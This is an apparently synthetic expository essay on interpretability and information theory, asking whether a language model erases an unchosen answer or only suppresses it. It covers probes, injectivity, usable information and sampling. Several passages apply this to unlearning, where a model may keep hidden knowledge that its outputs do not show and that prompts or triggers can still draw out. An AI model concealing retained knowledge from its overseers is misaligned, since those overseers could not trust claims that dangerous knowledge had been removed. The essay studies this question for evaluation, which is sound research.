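# Erasure versus suppression: has a language model lost an alternative, or only stopped selecting it?

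## Losing an alternative and not selecting it

Erasure and suppression are two accounts of what happens inside a language model to an answer it could have given but didn't. Under erasure, the model no longer carries information about that answer, while under suppression it still does but didn't select the answer when producing its output. The difference matters for whether models represent several possible answers before selecting one, and for whether training a model to forget dangerous knowledge removes that knowledge or only stops the model from expressing it.

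A graph is a set of numbered points (nodes) with edges between some of them. Consider one with the edges 1–11, 11–8, 8–2, 1–17, 17–13 and 13–2. A prompt lists these edges in scrambled order and asks a model for a path from 1 to 2. The model writes "1 11 8 2", which is correct, but "1 17 13 2" would also have been correct. Has the model lost the path through 17 and 13, or did it only not select it?

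The example follows an illustration in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, for which Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on graphs of this kind. The start is always 1 and the goal is always 2, but the other numbers change at random from graph to graph, so 17 has no meaning beyond the edges it appears in. Any information the model has about the second path therefore comes from the prompt.

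### From the edge list to the answer

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, here, node numbers. It holds a vector of numbers at each token position, and each layer in a stack updates that vector. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the result.

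The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position. The model therefore computes the states over the edge list once and caches them (strictly, it caches two linear transforms of them at each layer, the keys and values). Every later position can read from this cache, but nothing the model writes afterwards can change these cached states.

The last hidden state at the last position has a special job. Call it R. A final linear map, the readout, turns R into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, L, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

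p(i) = exp(L_i) / Σ_j exp(L_j)

Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, writes the whole step in one line, normalising R before the linear map. Token selection then picks the emitted token, Y, either by taking the most probable token or by sampling according to the probabilities.

Suppose that after the opening "1" the logit for 11 is 3.0, the logit for 17 is 2.5, and all other logits are far lower. Softmax gives 11 a probability of about 0.62 and 17 about 0.38. A model that always takes the top token writes 11. It then computes new states for the longer text "1 11" and scores the vocabulary again. A model that finds paths correctly should give 17 a low score at this step, whether or not it still holds information about 17, because no edge joins 11 to 17.

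### What the two words mean

An alternative, or branch, is an answer, path, reading or continuation that was available to the model but that it did not produce. Information about an alternative is recoverable at some place in the model if a reader from a stated class can work out the alternative from what is there better than a stated baseline can. Losing an alternative and not selecting it are both defined in terms of recoverability.

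- Suppression: the information is still recoverable at the place in question, but the model does not select the alternative.
- Erasure: the information was recoverable at that place and no longer is.

Neither definition can apply to one graph alone, because a "reader" that always output "1 17 13 2" without using the model would be right about our example every time. Recoverability is only meaningful across cases where the alternative varies. A second graph could have edges 1–13 and 17–2 in place of 1–17 and 13–2 but be otherwise identical. The model can still answer "1 11 8 2", but the unchosen path is now "1 13 17 2". Two prompts like these, which differ in the unchosen alternative but have the same choice and list of candidates, form a matched pair. A reader that has information about the unchosen path can distinguish the two prompts.

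Research on image generators makes much the same distinction. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) sorts methods for removing a concept into those that steer the generator away from it and those that destroy it. The criterion for erasure varies between papers, though. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as concealed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring it out without changing the weights, and as erased if none can. By that criterion, two methods of unlearning (further training meant to remove particular knowledge) count as erasure, although the paper acknowledges that a little more training can restore some of what they removed. Someone who can retrain the model could therefore reach a different verdict on the same weights from someone who can only prompt it.

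### Place, reader and period

No one can check the claim that "the model has lost the other path" without knowing where the information is supposed to be missing, for whom, and since when.

Whether an alternative has been lost depends on where in the model one looks. Loss is normal at the emitted token, since both members of the matched pair give the same token, 11. The logits may still differ between the two graphs. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a toy case that isolates this. The correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, R equals Z, and the logits for the answers 0 and 1 are 0 and Z − 2. The second logit is therefore always −2 or −1, so the model always answers "0" and is wrong half the time. Yet the second logit determines Z exactly, so in this toy model the information survives the readout and disappears only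 at token selection.

The remaining, larger places include a single hidden state at some middle layer, all the cached states together, and the weights, which hold what the model learned in training. An experimenter who clears one place can easily miss another. Some newer models combine attention with a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that each new token updates. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) reports that hiding a stored record only from attention leaves the recurrent state unchanged. The probabilities for the first output token still differed in all 216 synthetic test pairs and all 144 pairs from the unlearning benchmark TOFU.

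The choice of reader matters at least as much. The broadest reader is any mathematical function, however hard it is to find or compute. A probe is much more limited. It is a separate model, often a linear classifier, that researchers train to recover a stated variable from hidden states. The model's own later layers are also a reader, and they are the one that determines the model's behaviour. A probe may recover information from a vector that the later layers don't use, and an arbitrary function may recover information from the same vector that no probe trained so far can.

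Information can be lost between one layer and the next, after the model has written its choice, or over the course of training. Once the model has written its choice, the cached states over the edge list and at the last position of the prompt cannot change. Asking whether the model "forgets" the second path after writing 11 is therefore a question about the states at the new positions, unless the system around the model deletes parts of the cache. For unlearning, the period is a stretch of training, and the comparison is between the weights before and after it.

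### Showing that the information was there

Erasure means that the model had information about the second path and then lost it. If the model never had that information, failing to find it afterwards is not evidence of loss.

Even in the graph example, the model may never have found the alternative path. The prompt contains the edges 1–17, 17–13 and 13–2, but the model would still have to work out that they form a path from 1 to 2. It might have followed the edges back from the goal through 8 and 11 and stopped, in which case there was no second path to erase. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report that, in their trained path-finders, the states before the answer carry more information about the unused correct path than about a decoy path, so this concern does not apply to every model. It does apply to any other model until someone makes the same measurement on it.

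Ravulapalli and Chadha tested models of different sizes with prompts that list several pairs of an entity and a task, then ask for the task of one entity. They trained probes to read the right answer from a fixed middle layer of the Pythia models, a family whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. Guessing among the tasks in the prompt would give an accuracy of one in six, or about 0.17. The probes ended at 0.65 to 0.71 in the models with a billion parameters or more, but close to the guessing baseline in those with 160 and 410 million. A wrong answer from the small models is therefore not evidence of erasure, because no probe in the study had reliably found the information in them.

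A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a principle of method: a failed detection shows only that one instrument did not find the target in one set of cases, and the target may still be present in the model. A failed probe therefore needs a positive control, a measurement of something known to be present, to show that the instrument could have detected the target.

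### The prompt still lists the edges

A further difficulty, and I think the one most likely to mislead, is that the edge list is still in the text after the model has written "1 11 8 2", and later positions can attend to it. Suppose a probe then reads "1 17 13 2" from a late hidden state. The model may have kept a trace of the second path since before the choice (retention). Or the model's later computation, or the probe itself, may have worked the path out again from the edges (reconstruction).

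Reconstructing the alternative can take very little computation. In Sion's graphs each route ended in a reward, and the original plan was to decode the end point of the route that the model did not take. A check of 300 pilot graphs showed that this end point always carried the smallest reward printed in the prompt. A reader could have found it by looking for the smallest number, without tracing any route, so Sion dropped the target before measuring any activations. The choice itself can also reveal parts of the alternative. In our graph, anyone who knows the six nodes and the answer "1 11 8 2" can name 17 and 13 by elimination. Only their order remains open, so the matched pair swaps the order. But a matched pair rules out only readers that see only the choice and the candidates. The two prompts still contain different edges, and a probe may be detecting those.

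A well-known result bears on whether a model has lost an alternative. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts lead to different hidden states at the last position. The proof relies on the fact that the squared distance between the states of two prompts is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, which is a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing a parameter setting that gives the two prompts different states. Randomly initialised parameters therefore give them different states with probability one, and the paper shows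 that this remains true after any finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps.

They also looked for collisions in trained models and found none in about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts. Their algorithm reconstructs a prompt from the model and the hidden states at every position of one layer. It tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until the computed state matches the observed one, then moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average.

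In the running example, the two members of the matched pair therefore give different final states. The difference remains after the model has made its choice, because the edge list followed by "1 11 8 2" is only a longer token sequence, which the theorem also covers. If the reader may be any function, such a model never erases anything that the prompt determines, and the term "erasure" is of no use. Nikolaou and colleagues make roughly this point when they write that a probe's failure is not due to missing information.

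They are right for an unlimited reader. But the theorem guarantees only that the two states differ, and the difference could be in a distant decimal place. It does not show that the model ever joined the edges 1–17, 17–13 and 13–2 into a path, because an unlimited reader can recover the edges and join them itself. It also does not show whether the later layers can use the difference. And it concerns information in the prompt, so it has no bearing on whether further training has removed a fact that the model once held in its weights.

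Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, stresses that the injectivity result holds for finite sets of prompts and real-valued parameters, and does not cover clipping or low-precision updates. In tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, he found no collisions at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers. In longer contexts, the pairs of prompts that were hardest to tell apart were also closer together relative to how much their texts differed.

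A decoder with limited computation can recover very little of a model's input from its hidden states. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze a small transformer trained on next-token prediction and trained a second network to reproduce 512-token inputs from the transformer's last hidden state alone. The decoder got 5.0% of the tokens right, compared with 4.7% from an untrained transformer and 33.5% from one trained to reproduce its own input, so the method can recover much more when a state holds the information in usable form. This is compatible with Nikolaou and colleagues' result, because their algorithm uses the states at every position and they leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. Reproducing a 512-token text also requires far more information from one vector than identifying a single unchosen path, so Badger's figure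 is weak evidence of how well a probe for that path would do.

I think "any function" is the wrong reader for most questions about erasure, because the answer is then fixed before any test. A claim worth testing is about a specific, limited reader, so a stronger one might overturn it.

### Cases in between

With limited readers, some cases fit neither definition neatly.

Information about the alternative may weaken without disappearing. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies a small network whose training suppresses one output. In one version of the model, training on the other outputs alone was enough to shrink the signal for the suppressed one, but stronger probes could still detect some of it. Whether that counts as erasure depends on which probe one chose as the test beforehand.

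The information may also have changed form. At the end of training, a probe on the best layer of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model was more accurate than one on the final layer by 0.317. Ravulapalli and Chadha rightly decline to interpret this gap as loss, since the final layers may hold the same information in a form that a linear classifier handles badly. Researchers can at least check for such changes across training by comparing a frozen probe, which they fit once and apply unchanged, with one that they refit at each checkpoint. If the frozen probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the information has moved or is encoded differently.

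Information can also be present in a model but unavailable to later computation. Another network in *Hidden not Deleted* passes its score for the suppressed output through a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Training pushed the score below zero. The scores still differ between inputs before the ReLU, but those differences are lost wherever the scores are negative. For those inputs, the model shows suppression before the ReLU and erasure after it. Restoring a single parameter from an earlier checkpoint partly exposed the score again. The paper does not claim that unlearning in large language models works this way.

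Bell's work on hidden states points to a milder version in full-sized models. Bell measures the mismatch between the directions in which nudging a hidden state strongly changes the next-token probabilities and the directions in which the states of different prompts differ most. The measure equals 1 when the two patterns coincide, and it ranged from 1.7 to 9.3 in five pretrained models. The two graphs of the matched pair could therefore produce states that differ clearly, but mostly in directions that barely affect the next-token probabilities. A probe would find the unchosen path in those directions. The path would barely affect the readout, although it might still affect later positions through the cache.

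## Theory: what hidden states can hold that output probabilities do not show

Bell's measurements suggest that two prompts can have clearly different hidden states but nearly the same next-token probabilities. We can use information theory to state this exactly and to show what we can conclude from the probabilities alone.

Let B identify the alternative. In the matched pair, B = 0 when the unchosen path is "1 17 13 2" and B = 1 when it is "1 13 17 2". Entropy, H(B), is the average uncertainty about B before one sees anything else. If a test set contains both versions equally often, H(B) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The conditional entropy, H(B|X), is the average uncertainty left after one sees X and can compute anything from it. Mutual information, I(B;X) = H(B) − H(B|X), is how much seeing X reduces the uncertainty.

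### From the hidden state to the emitted token

The model computes the logits L from the last hidden state R, and then selects the token Y using L. Ravulapalli and Chadha order the uncertainty at these three places with the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. With B as the unknown, the ordering is:

H(B|R) ≤ H(B|L) ≤ H(B|Y)

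For the first step, the readout computes L from R, so knowing L as well as R adds no information about B, and H(B|R,L) = H(B|R). Conditioning on L alone can only leave the uncertainty equal or greater, so H(B|R) ≤ H(B|L).

The second step works the same way. Y depends only on L and, if the model samples, on a random draw unrelated to B. So someone who has L learns nothing more about B from Y, and someone who has only Y knows at most as much about B as someone who has L.

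The probabilities fall between L and Y in this ordering. In exact arithmetic, softmax discards only a constant added to every logit, because exp(L_i + k) = exp(k) · exp(L_i) and the factor exp(k) cancels in the division.

### A direction the probabilities cannot show

Suppose the model has written "1 11" and the vocabulary contains only 8, 13 and 17. Let R have two coordinates, (1, B). Let the readout's rows be (4, c) for token 8, (1, c) for token 13 and (1, c) for token 17. Multiplying each row by R gives the logits:

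L = (4 + cB, 1 + cB, 1 + cB)

The second coordinate of R is a direction, v, that the readout maps to the same number c for every token. Anyone who can see R can read B from it. If c = 2, the raw logits also reveal B, because they are (4, 1, 1) for one graph and (6, 3, 3) for the other. Softmax turns both into probabilities of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so sampling a thousand one-token continuations would not help identify B.

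If c = 0, the logits are (4, 1, 1) for both graphs. The information is still in R, but the readout does not carry it into the logits.

### An answer that never changes

In Ravulapalli and Chadha's toy model, R = B and the logits are 0 and B − 2. The second token's probability is 0.12 when B = 0 and 0.27 when B = 1, so the probabilities identify B as exactly as the logits do. A model that always takes the top token loses this information one step later, because it picks the first token for either value of B. If the model samples instead, a single token removes only about 0.03 bits of uncertainty about B, though enough samples from the same prompt would reveal which probability produced them.

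The table gives the uncertainty about B, in bits, that remains at each place when the model takes the top token.

| Place | Shared shift, c = 2 | Shared shift, c = 0 | Answer that never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logits L | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Emitted token Y | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ravulapalli and Chadha built their example to show that a probe's success on a model's errors does not establish that the readout has lost the answer. In the example, B is the correct answer, so the model is wrong whenever B = 1. A probe on R is right on every one of those errors, but a reader of the logits would be too.

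The readout discards I(B;R|L) = H(B|L) − H(B|R) bits of information about B, which is zero here. Comparing a probe on the hidden state R with the emitted token Y instead measures H(B|Y) − H(B|R), which is 1 bit. A fair test of the readout also trains a probe on the logits L, as Ravulapalli and Chadha did in a comparison on two Pythia checkpoints.

### What probabilities can and cannot prove

The model computes the probabilities from R, so if they change with B, R carries information about B, and so must the states from which the model computed R. Probabilities that do not change with B do not show whether that information has been lost, because R may hold B in full, as it does in both versions of the shared-shift example.

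In the running example, the model gave 17 a probability of 0.38 after the opening "1". Suppose in the other graph, where 13 is the neighbour of 1, it gives 13 the same probability. The probabilities at this step then vary with B. At the next step, after "1 11", 13 and 17 may each get 0.045 in both graphs. Someone who looked only at the second step's probabilities would see no sign of the alternative, although the cached states from the first step have not changed.

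The edge 1–17 or 1–13 is enough to determine B in this pair. A positive result, in which the probabilities track B, may therefore show only that R carries the edge, not that the model found or retained a path.

A non-zero probability for the alternative does not by itself show that the model represents it. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, because the exponential of any finite logit is positive. Token 17 would still have a probability of 0.045 if R had no second coordinate.

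An alternative may also have a fairly high probability just because it is a common word. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Such a neuron can raise the logit of a common word even if the model does not represent that word as a possible answer. Evidence that the model represents an alternative therefore has to be a change in probability when only the alternative changes.

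### Invisible directions in trained models

A direction can be exactly invisible in the output probabilities only if the weights are arranged in a special way. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows how to reverse softmax and the readout together. The method takes the logarithm of each token's probability and subtracts the log probability of one reference token. This removes the unknown shared constant and leaves a linear function of R. If enough of these differences are linearly independent, the full set of probabilities determines R.

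That condition is slightly stricter than requiring the readout to have full rank, which *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) assumes for convenience. With c = 2, the toy readout has full rank, so R can be recovered from the logits. But subtracting one row from another cancels c, which removes the second coordinate of R. Nazir and colleagues report that they easily avoid this kind of failure in practice. They use a random set of tokens, about 100 more than R has dimensions, because some of the first tokens in the vocabulary have nearly dependent rows.

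The full probabilities can reveal a great deal about the prompt. Nazir and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct hidden prompts from Llama 2 Chat's probabilities. It recovered 24% of test prompts exactly from one generation step. A version trained on 32 steps and given 64 recovered 51%.

Nearly invisible directions are common, however. GPT-2 Small's readout maps a 768-dimensional state to 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the directions of the state by how strongly the readout stretches them and found that the stretch drops sharply to almost zero around the 755th, so about a dozen directions have hardly any direct effect on the logits.

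Some high-norm neurons in the last layer write almost exclusively to those directions. Stolfo and colleagues traced most of these neurons' effect to the normalisation that models apply just before the readout. When a neuron lengthens the state in an invisible direction, normalisation shrinks the state's components in all the visible ones. The logits move closer together, so the model becomes less confident, but the ranking of tokens barely changes. Stolfo and colleagues found these neurons in several model families, at sizes of up to 7 billion parameters.

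The shared-shift example leaves out this effect. Take c = 0 and suppose the model divides R by its root-mean-square size before the readout. The states (1, 0) and (1, 1) become roughly (1.41, 0) and (1, 1), and the probability of token 8 is 0.97 for one graph and 0.91 for the other. The model's confidence now depends on B, although the readout still does not use the second coordinate. If the model coded B as (1, 1) and (1, −1), the two states would have the same length and the probabilities would again not reveal B.

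In earlier layers, directions that barely affect the readout can have large effects on behaviour. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues studied the 5% of directions that the readout stretches least in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026). *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) had examined this part of the state and called it "dark". Kuleshova and colleagues gave models passages that contradict well-known facts and checked whether the models preferred the passage's answer. They then shuffled the dark part of the hidden states between token positions in layers 20 to 23, except at the first token.

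The dark shuffle reduced the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer from 88% to 22% on one set of questions. Shuffling other directions, chosen to do the same damage to ordinary text prediction, left it at 81%. The dark shuffle barely affected answers to questions about facts in the model's memory. Its effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where the share fell from 83% to 65%. Applying the readout directly to these middle-layer states would reveal little of what the shuffle disturbed, yet the later layers clearly use it.

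R itself, however, is the output of the last layer, which in a standard transformer goes only to the readout. No later position attends to it, so information about B in an exactly invisible direction of R cannot affect anything the model writes. The alternative can influence later text only if the model also holds it at earlier layers.

### A theorem about insensitive directions

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, offer a general theorem to explain how an unlearned model's hidden states could keep information that its output does not show. C is the context (the prompt and the tokens written so far), S is the sensitive content of the correct response, and W is the readout matrix. A direction v of length 1 is ε-insensitive if some constant λ lies within ε of every entry of Wv. In the shared-shift example, every entry equals c, so ε = 0.

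They split the state into parts:

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ

Here r₀ is the average state, and μ_S is the average displacement from it along v for cases with content S. The remaining variation along v is ζ, and ξ is the variation in all other directions. Any state allows this split. The theorem then assumes that ζ and ξ are independent of both C and S, and that ζ follows a normal distribution with variance τ². Its two bounds are:

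I(S;R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S;Y|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

N(μ_S) is the entropy power of μ_S, the variance of a normal distribution with the same differential entropy. For the first bound, Reisizadeh and colleagues project R onto v to get μ_S + ζ, then apply the entropy power inequality, which says that the entropy power of a sum of independent variables is at least the sum of their entropy powers. For the second, they show that changing S moves the logits by at most ε times the change in μ_S, after discarding the shared constant.

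The first bound does not depend on the readout, and ε appears only in the second. Reisizadeh and colleagues correctly conclude that an output can leak nothing about S while the state holds any amount of information about S, but the theorem does not prove this.

One problem is that only the second bound conditions on the context. In the paper's model, R = f(C), so the context fixes R, and the emitted token depends only on R and the sampling draw. I(S;Y|C) is therefore zero for every readout, whether or not it has an insensitive direction. It is zero even for a model that gives the sensitive answer every time, so the second bound, though true, cannot distinguish a model that hides the answer from one that states it. The first quantity would also be zero if it were conditioned on C.

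The noise assumption is a more serious problem, because it prevents any deterministic model from meeting the theorem's assumptions with τ² above zero. The theorem requires ζ to be independent of C and S. But C determines R, so C and S together determine ζ. If ζ is both determined by C and S and independent of them, it must be constant, and its variance τ² must be zero. Adding random noise to the hidden states would remove the contradiction, but ordinary inference has no such noise.

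The entropy power is also a problem. There are finitely many responses of bounded length, so μ_S takes finitely many values and its entropy power is zero. The first bound then reduces to I(S;R) ≥ 0. Reisizadeh and colleagues appeal to continuous representations of meaning, but this does not help, because only finitely many points in the continuous space occur.

The shared-shift example establishes the conclusion without conditioning on the context or adding noise. When c = 0, R determines B, but the output distribution is the same for both values of B, so I(B;R) is 1 bit and I(B;Y) is zero.

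One of their lemmas extends the example to directions that change the logits only slightly. If no logit changes by more than δ, the old and new output distributions differ by at most δ²/2 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The bound holds without any assumption about noise.

Suppose that B moves R by a distance d along an ε-insensitive direction and changes nothing else. If the two values of B are equally likely, the lemma and the convexity of the divergence give I(B;Y) ≤ ε²d²/4 nats. For ε = 0.1 and d = 1, one emitted token carries at most 0.0025 nats, or about 0.004 bits, of information about B, although R still determines B. Getting half a bit would take at least about 140 independent samples of that token.

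The limit applies to emitted tokens. Someone who can read the exact probabilities can determine B from a single reading, because any difference between the two distributions reveals it. A claim about leakage through "the output" is therefore too vague unless it specifies whether the user sees only the text or every probability.

This shows that a model can suppress an alternative without erasing it. Finding out whether unlearning methods do this requires experiments, such as training probes on unlearned models, as Reisizadeh and colleagues did.

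### Information that a limited reader can use

Mutual information has a more basic defect as a measure of forgetting. Take a set of factual questions, each with one correct answer S. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely lead to different final states R. The state therefore identifies the question, and the question determines the answer, so I(S;R) equals its maximum, H(S). This is true after unlearning and even for a model that never learned the answers, because a reader with no limits can match each state to its question and look up the answer in its own answer key.

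Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited reader with a stated family of prediction rules, V. Each rule takes an observation and returns a probability for every possible value of B. The reader's remaining uncertainty, H_V(B|R), is the lowest average log loss that any rule in V can reach when it sees R. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the rule gave to the true value. Usable information is the improvement over the best rule in V that sees nothing:

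I_V(R→B) = H_V(B|∅) − H_V(B|R)

Xu and colleagues require that every reader be able to ignore the observation, so usable information is never negative. The measure equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible rule, and the most a linear probe could extract if V contains only linear classifiers. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a state can hold much information about a variable but little usable information if it encodes the variable in a highly nonlinear form.

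Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with a known public key. The ciphertext determines the message, so a reader with unlimited computing power learns as much from either. A reader that can only analyse ordinary language learns almost nothing until the message is decrypted. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that such gains do not violate the data processing inequality, because processing makes existing information easier to use without creating new information.

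The ordering H(B|R) ≤ H(B|L) ≤ H(B|Y) can therefore fail for a limited reader. For example, suppose B is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and R is a single number that is 0 when B = 0 and equally likely to be −2 or 2 when B = 1. If the three logits are 0, R − 1 and −R − 1, a model that takes the top token emits the first token when B = 0 and one of the other two when B = 1.

A logistic classifier's log-odds must change linearly with R. Because the two cases with B = 1 lie on either side of the case with B = 0, the classifier can't achieve a lower log loss than it would by ignoring R, and 1 bit of uncertainty about B remains. The same kind of classifier identifies B perfectly when given the emitted token, with a separate indicator for each token in the vocabulary. A linear probe on R can therefore fail even when the output reveals B completely.

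If a reader can find B in the probabilities, some reader can also find it in R, but the second reader may have to apply the readout and softmax first. Inferring that B is readable from R therefore requires that the readers allowed on R can perform any such steps. Linear readers of the logits meet this condition if R is the state after normalisation, because a linear function of the logits is also a linear function of R. Linear readers of the probabilities are not guaranteed to meet it, because softmax is nonlinear.

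Measuring usable information also lets us apply the definitions of erasure and suppression. Information about B is recoverable at R, for the family V, if I_V(R→B) exceeds zero by more than sampling error. The baseline can include any information the reader would have without R. For the unchosen path, this is the model's choice and the list of candidates, and we measure how much further the loss falls when the reader is also given R. *Data Checklist* and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* both use a conditional version of usable information that computes this kind of difference.

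Xu and colleagues also prove that one can estimate usable information from a finite sample. The error bound depends on how complex the family V is, and it typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. A richer family can use more complicated encodings, but it needs more data and can overfit.

If an unlimited reader cannot recover B from all the states that feed a computation, nothing later in that computation can bring B back. This does not hold for limited readers. A linear reader that loses B at layer 20 may find it again at layer 25, because the layers in between can put the information back into a form that a linear reader can use.

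## Output evidence: scores, samples and forced continuations

A probe needs access to a model's hidden states, which most users don't have. They see text and perhaps the scores of a few tokens. Researchers also rely heavily on outputs, because outputs are easy to collect and every model produces them.

As with the probabilities, an output that changes with the alternative shows that the hidden states carried information about it. An unchanged output is consistent with both erasure and suppression, and its strength as evidence depends mostly on how much of the output the experimenter examined.

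### Scores

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much irrelevant information reaches the logits of three vision-language models. They showed each model a picture, asked whether it contained a certain object, and told the model to reply in one word. They trained linear probes to read other facts about the picture from the hidden states, or from the logits for that word.

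One of these facts was whether a photograph contained a person, when the question was about something else. The table gives the probes' balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.50.

| What the probe could see | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the best layer | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Two leading logits ("Yes" and "No") | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two logits per layer of the model (66 to 82) | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
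| Several hundred logits | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Several hundred, but only the top 20 for each question visible | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Probes could not detect the person from the scores for "Yes" and "No" alone, but with several hundred scores they did almost as well as with the best hidden layer. In the last row, the probes had only the 20 highest scores, as exposed by some commercial services, and did only a little better than guessing. A negative result therefore applies only to the scores the probe was given.

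The positive result shows that information not needed for the answer can pass through the readout. But the person in the photograph is part of the input, like an edge in the running example's prompt, and not an answer the model could have given to the question.

When a model answers wrongly, the right answer is an alternative it did not select, so wrong answers provide a closer test. Ravulapalli and Chadha asked whether the right answer is easier to read from the last hidden state, R, than from the logits, L. They used two checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and prompts like those in their middle-layer tests. Each prompt had six entities, and the tasks came from a pool of 25. They trained one logistic classifier on R and another on the logits of the 25 tasks, and they worded the prompts differently for training, validation and testing.

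Ravulapalli and Chadha subtracted the state classifier's log loss from the logit classifier's. A difference clearly above zero would have suggested that the readout discards information this kind of classifier can use. On the fully trained model's 193 errors, the difference was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162, so they detected no advantage for the hidden state.

This could mean that the readout loses nothing, or that the classifiers were too weak to find the answer in either place. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because both classifiers scored close to chance. The state classifier identified the right task on 14.0% of the errors and the logit classifier on 18.1%, while guessing among the six tasks in the prompt would give about 17%. Each classifier had only 20 training examples per task and was applied to unfamiliar wording. The study also used only one random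 seed and one test template.

At the early checkpoint, the logit classifier's loss was 1.811 lower than the hidden-state classifier's, even though the logits L cannot contain more information than the hidden state R. The gap must therefore come from how the classifiers were fitted. The hidden-state classifier probably overfitted, because its input has many more coordinates.

The same model's results were very different on another set of prompts, for which Ravulapalli and Chadha chose the best layer at each checkpoint. The probe identified the right task on 225 of the final model's 272 errors, and in 147 of those 225 the model had given that task a probability below one in six. A low score for the alternative is therefore not evidence that the hidden states lack it.

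A high rank can mislead in the other direction. In the comparison of R with L, the right task had the second-highest score on 43 of the 193 late errors, or 22%. If the six tasks in the prompt always took the top six places and were ranked at random, the right task would come second in 20% of the errors. Its high rank may therefore come mostly from its appearing in the prompt.

A task that makes the model compute the answer avoids this problem. Ravulapalli and Chadha also had six models track the value of a variable through Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe on its hidden states recovered the right one at 5.8 to 9.3 times the guessing rate, but the probe did no better than the logits in any of the six models. In this case the right answer seems to have survived as far as the scores and dropped out at token selection.

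### Samples

Without access to the scores, a researcher can run the model many times on the same prompt and count how often each answer appears. Aina and Linzen (2021) did this in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, using sentence openings that allow two readings, such as "Even though the band left the party". The party may be what the band left, or it may be the subject of the next clause, as in "Even though the band left, the party went on for another hour".

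Researchers sampled 100 completions of each opening from GPT-2 and from an older recurrent network, and classified them with an automatic parser. The second reading made up an average of 3% of GPT-2's completions and 4% of the recurrent network's. Adding a comma after "left", or one more word such as "went", raised its share to nearly 100%.

So a reading that the models almost never sampled was available as soon as the text required it. A smaller experiment could easily have missed it. If a reading has a 3% chance of appearing in each sample, 16 samples will miss it about 61% of the time, and even 100 samples will miss it about 5% of the time.

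The sampling method also affects how often a reading appears. For openings such as "The employees understood the contract", the less common reading accounted for 27% of GPT-2's completions under plain sampling. Its share fell to 22% when Aina and Linzen restricted sampling to the most probable words that together made up 60% of the probability.

When the samples include both readings, the model assigns some probability to each. That doesn't show that the model represented both at the end of the opening, because the reading in each completion may be determined only when the model samples the next word. Experiments that change the model's internal features can test more directly whether it represented both.

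Some completions suggested that a rejected reading can persist. After openings with the extra word but no comma, about 25% of GPT-2's completions resembled "As the couple danced the tango began, the paparazzi swooned". Here "the tango" is the subject of "began", but another main clause follows, as if "the tango began" were still part of the opening clause. Such completions almost never occurred when the opening also had the comma. Aina and Linzen attribute them to a lingering effect of the first reading. That would be evidence against erasure, but the words without their comma are still in the context, so the model may encounter the same ambiguity again each time it attends to them.

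### Searching beyond the top choice

Sampling is a poor way to find a long alternative. A passage of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has only about a 1% chance of appearing in full in any one sample. Beam search is more efficient. At each step it extends several partial texts and keeps the most probable ones, so it can find a passage whose first token is not the model's top choice.

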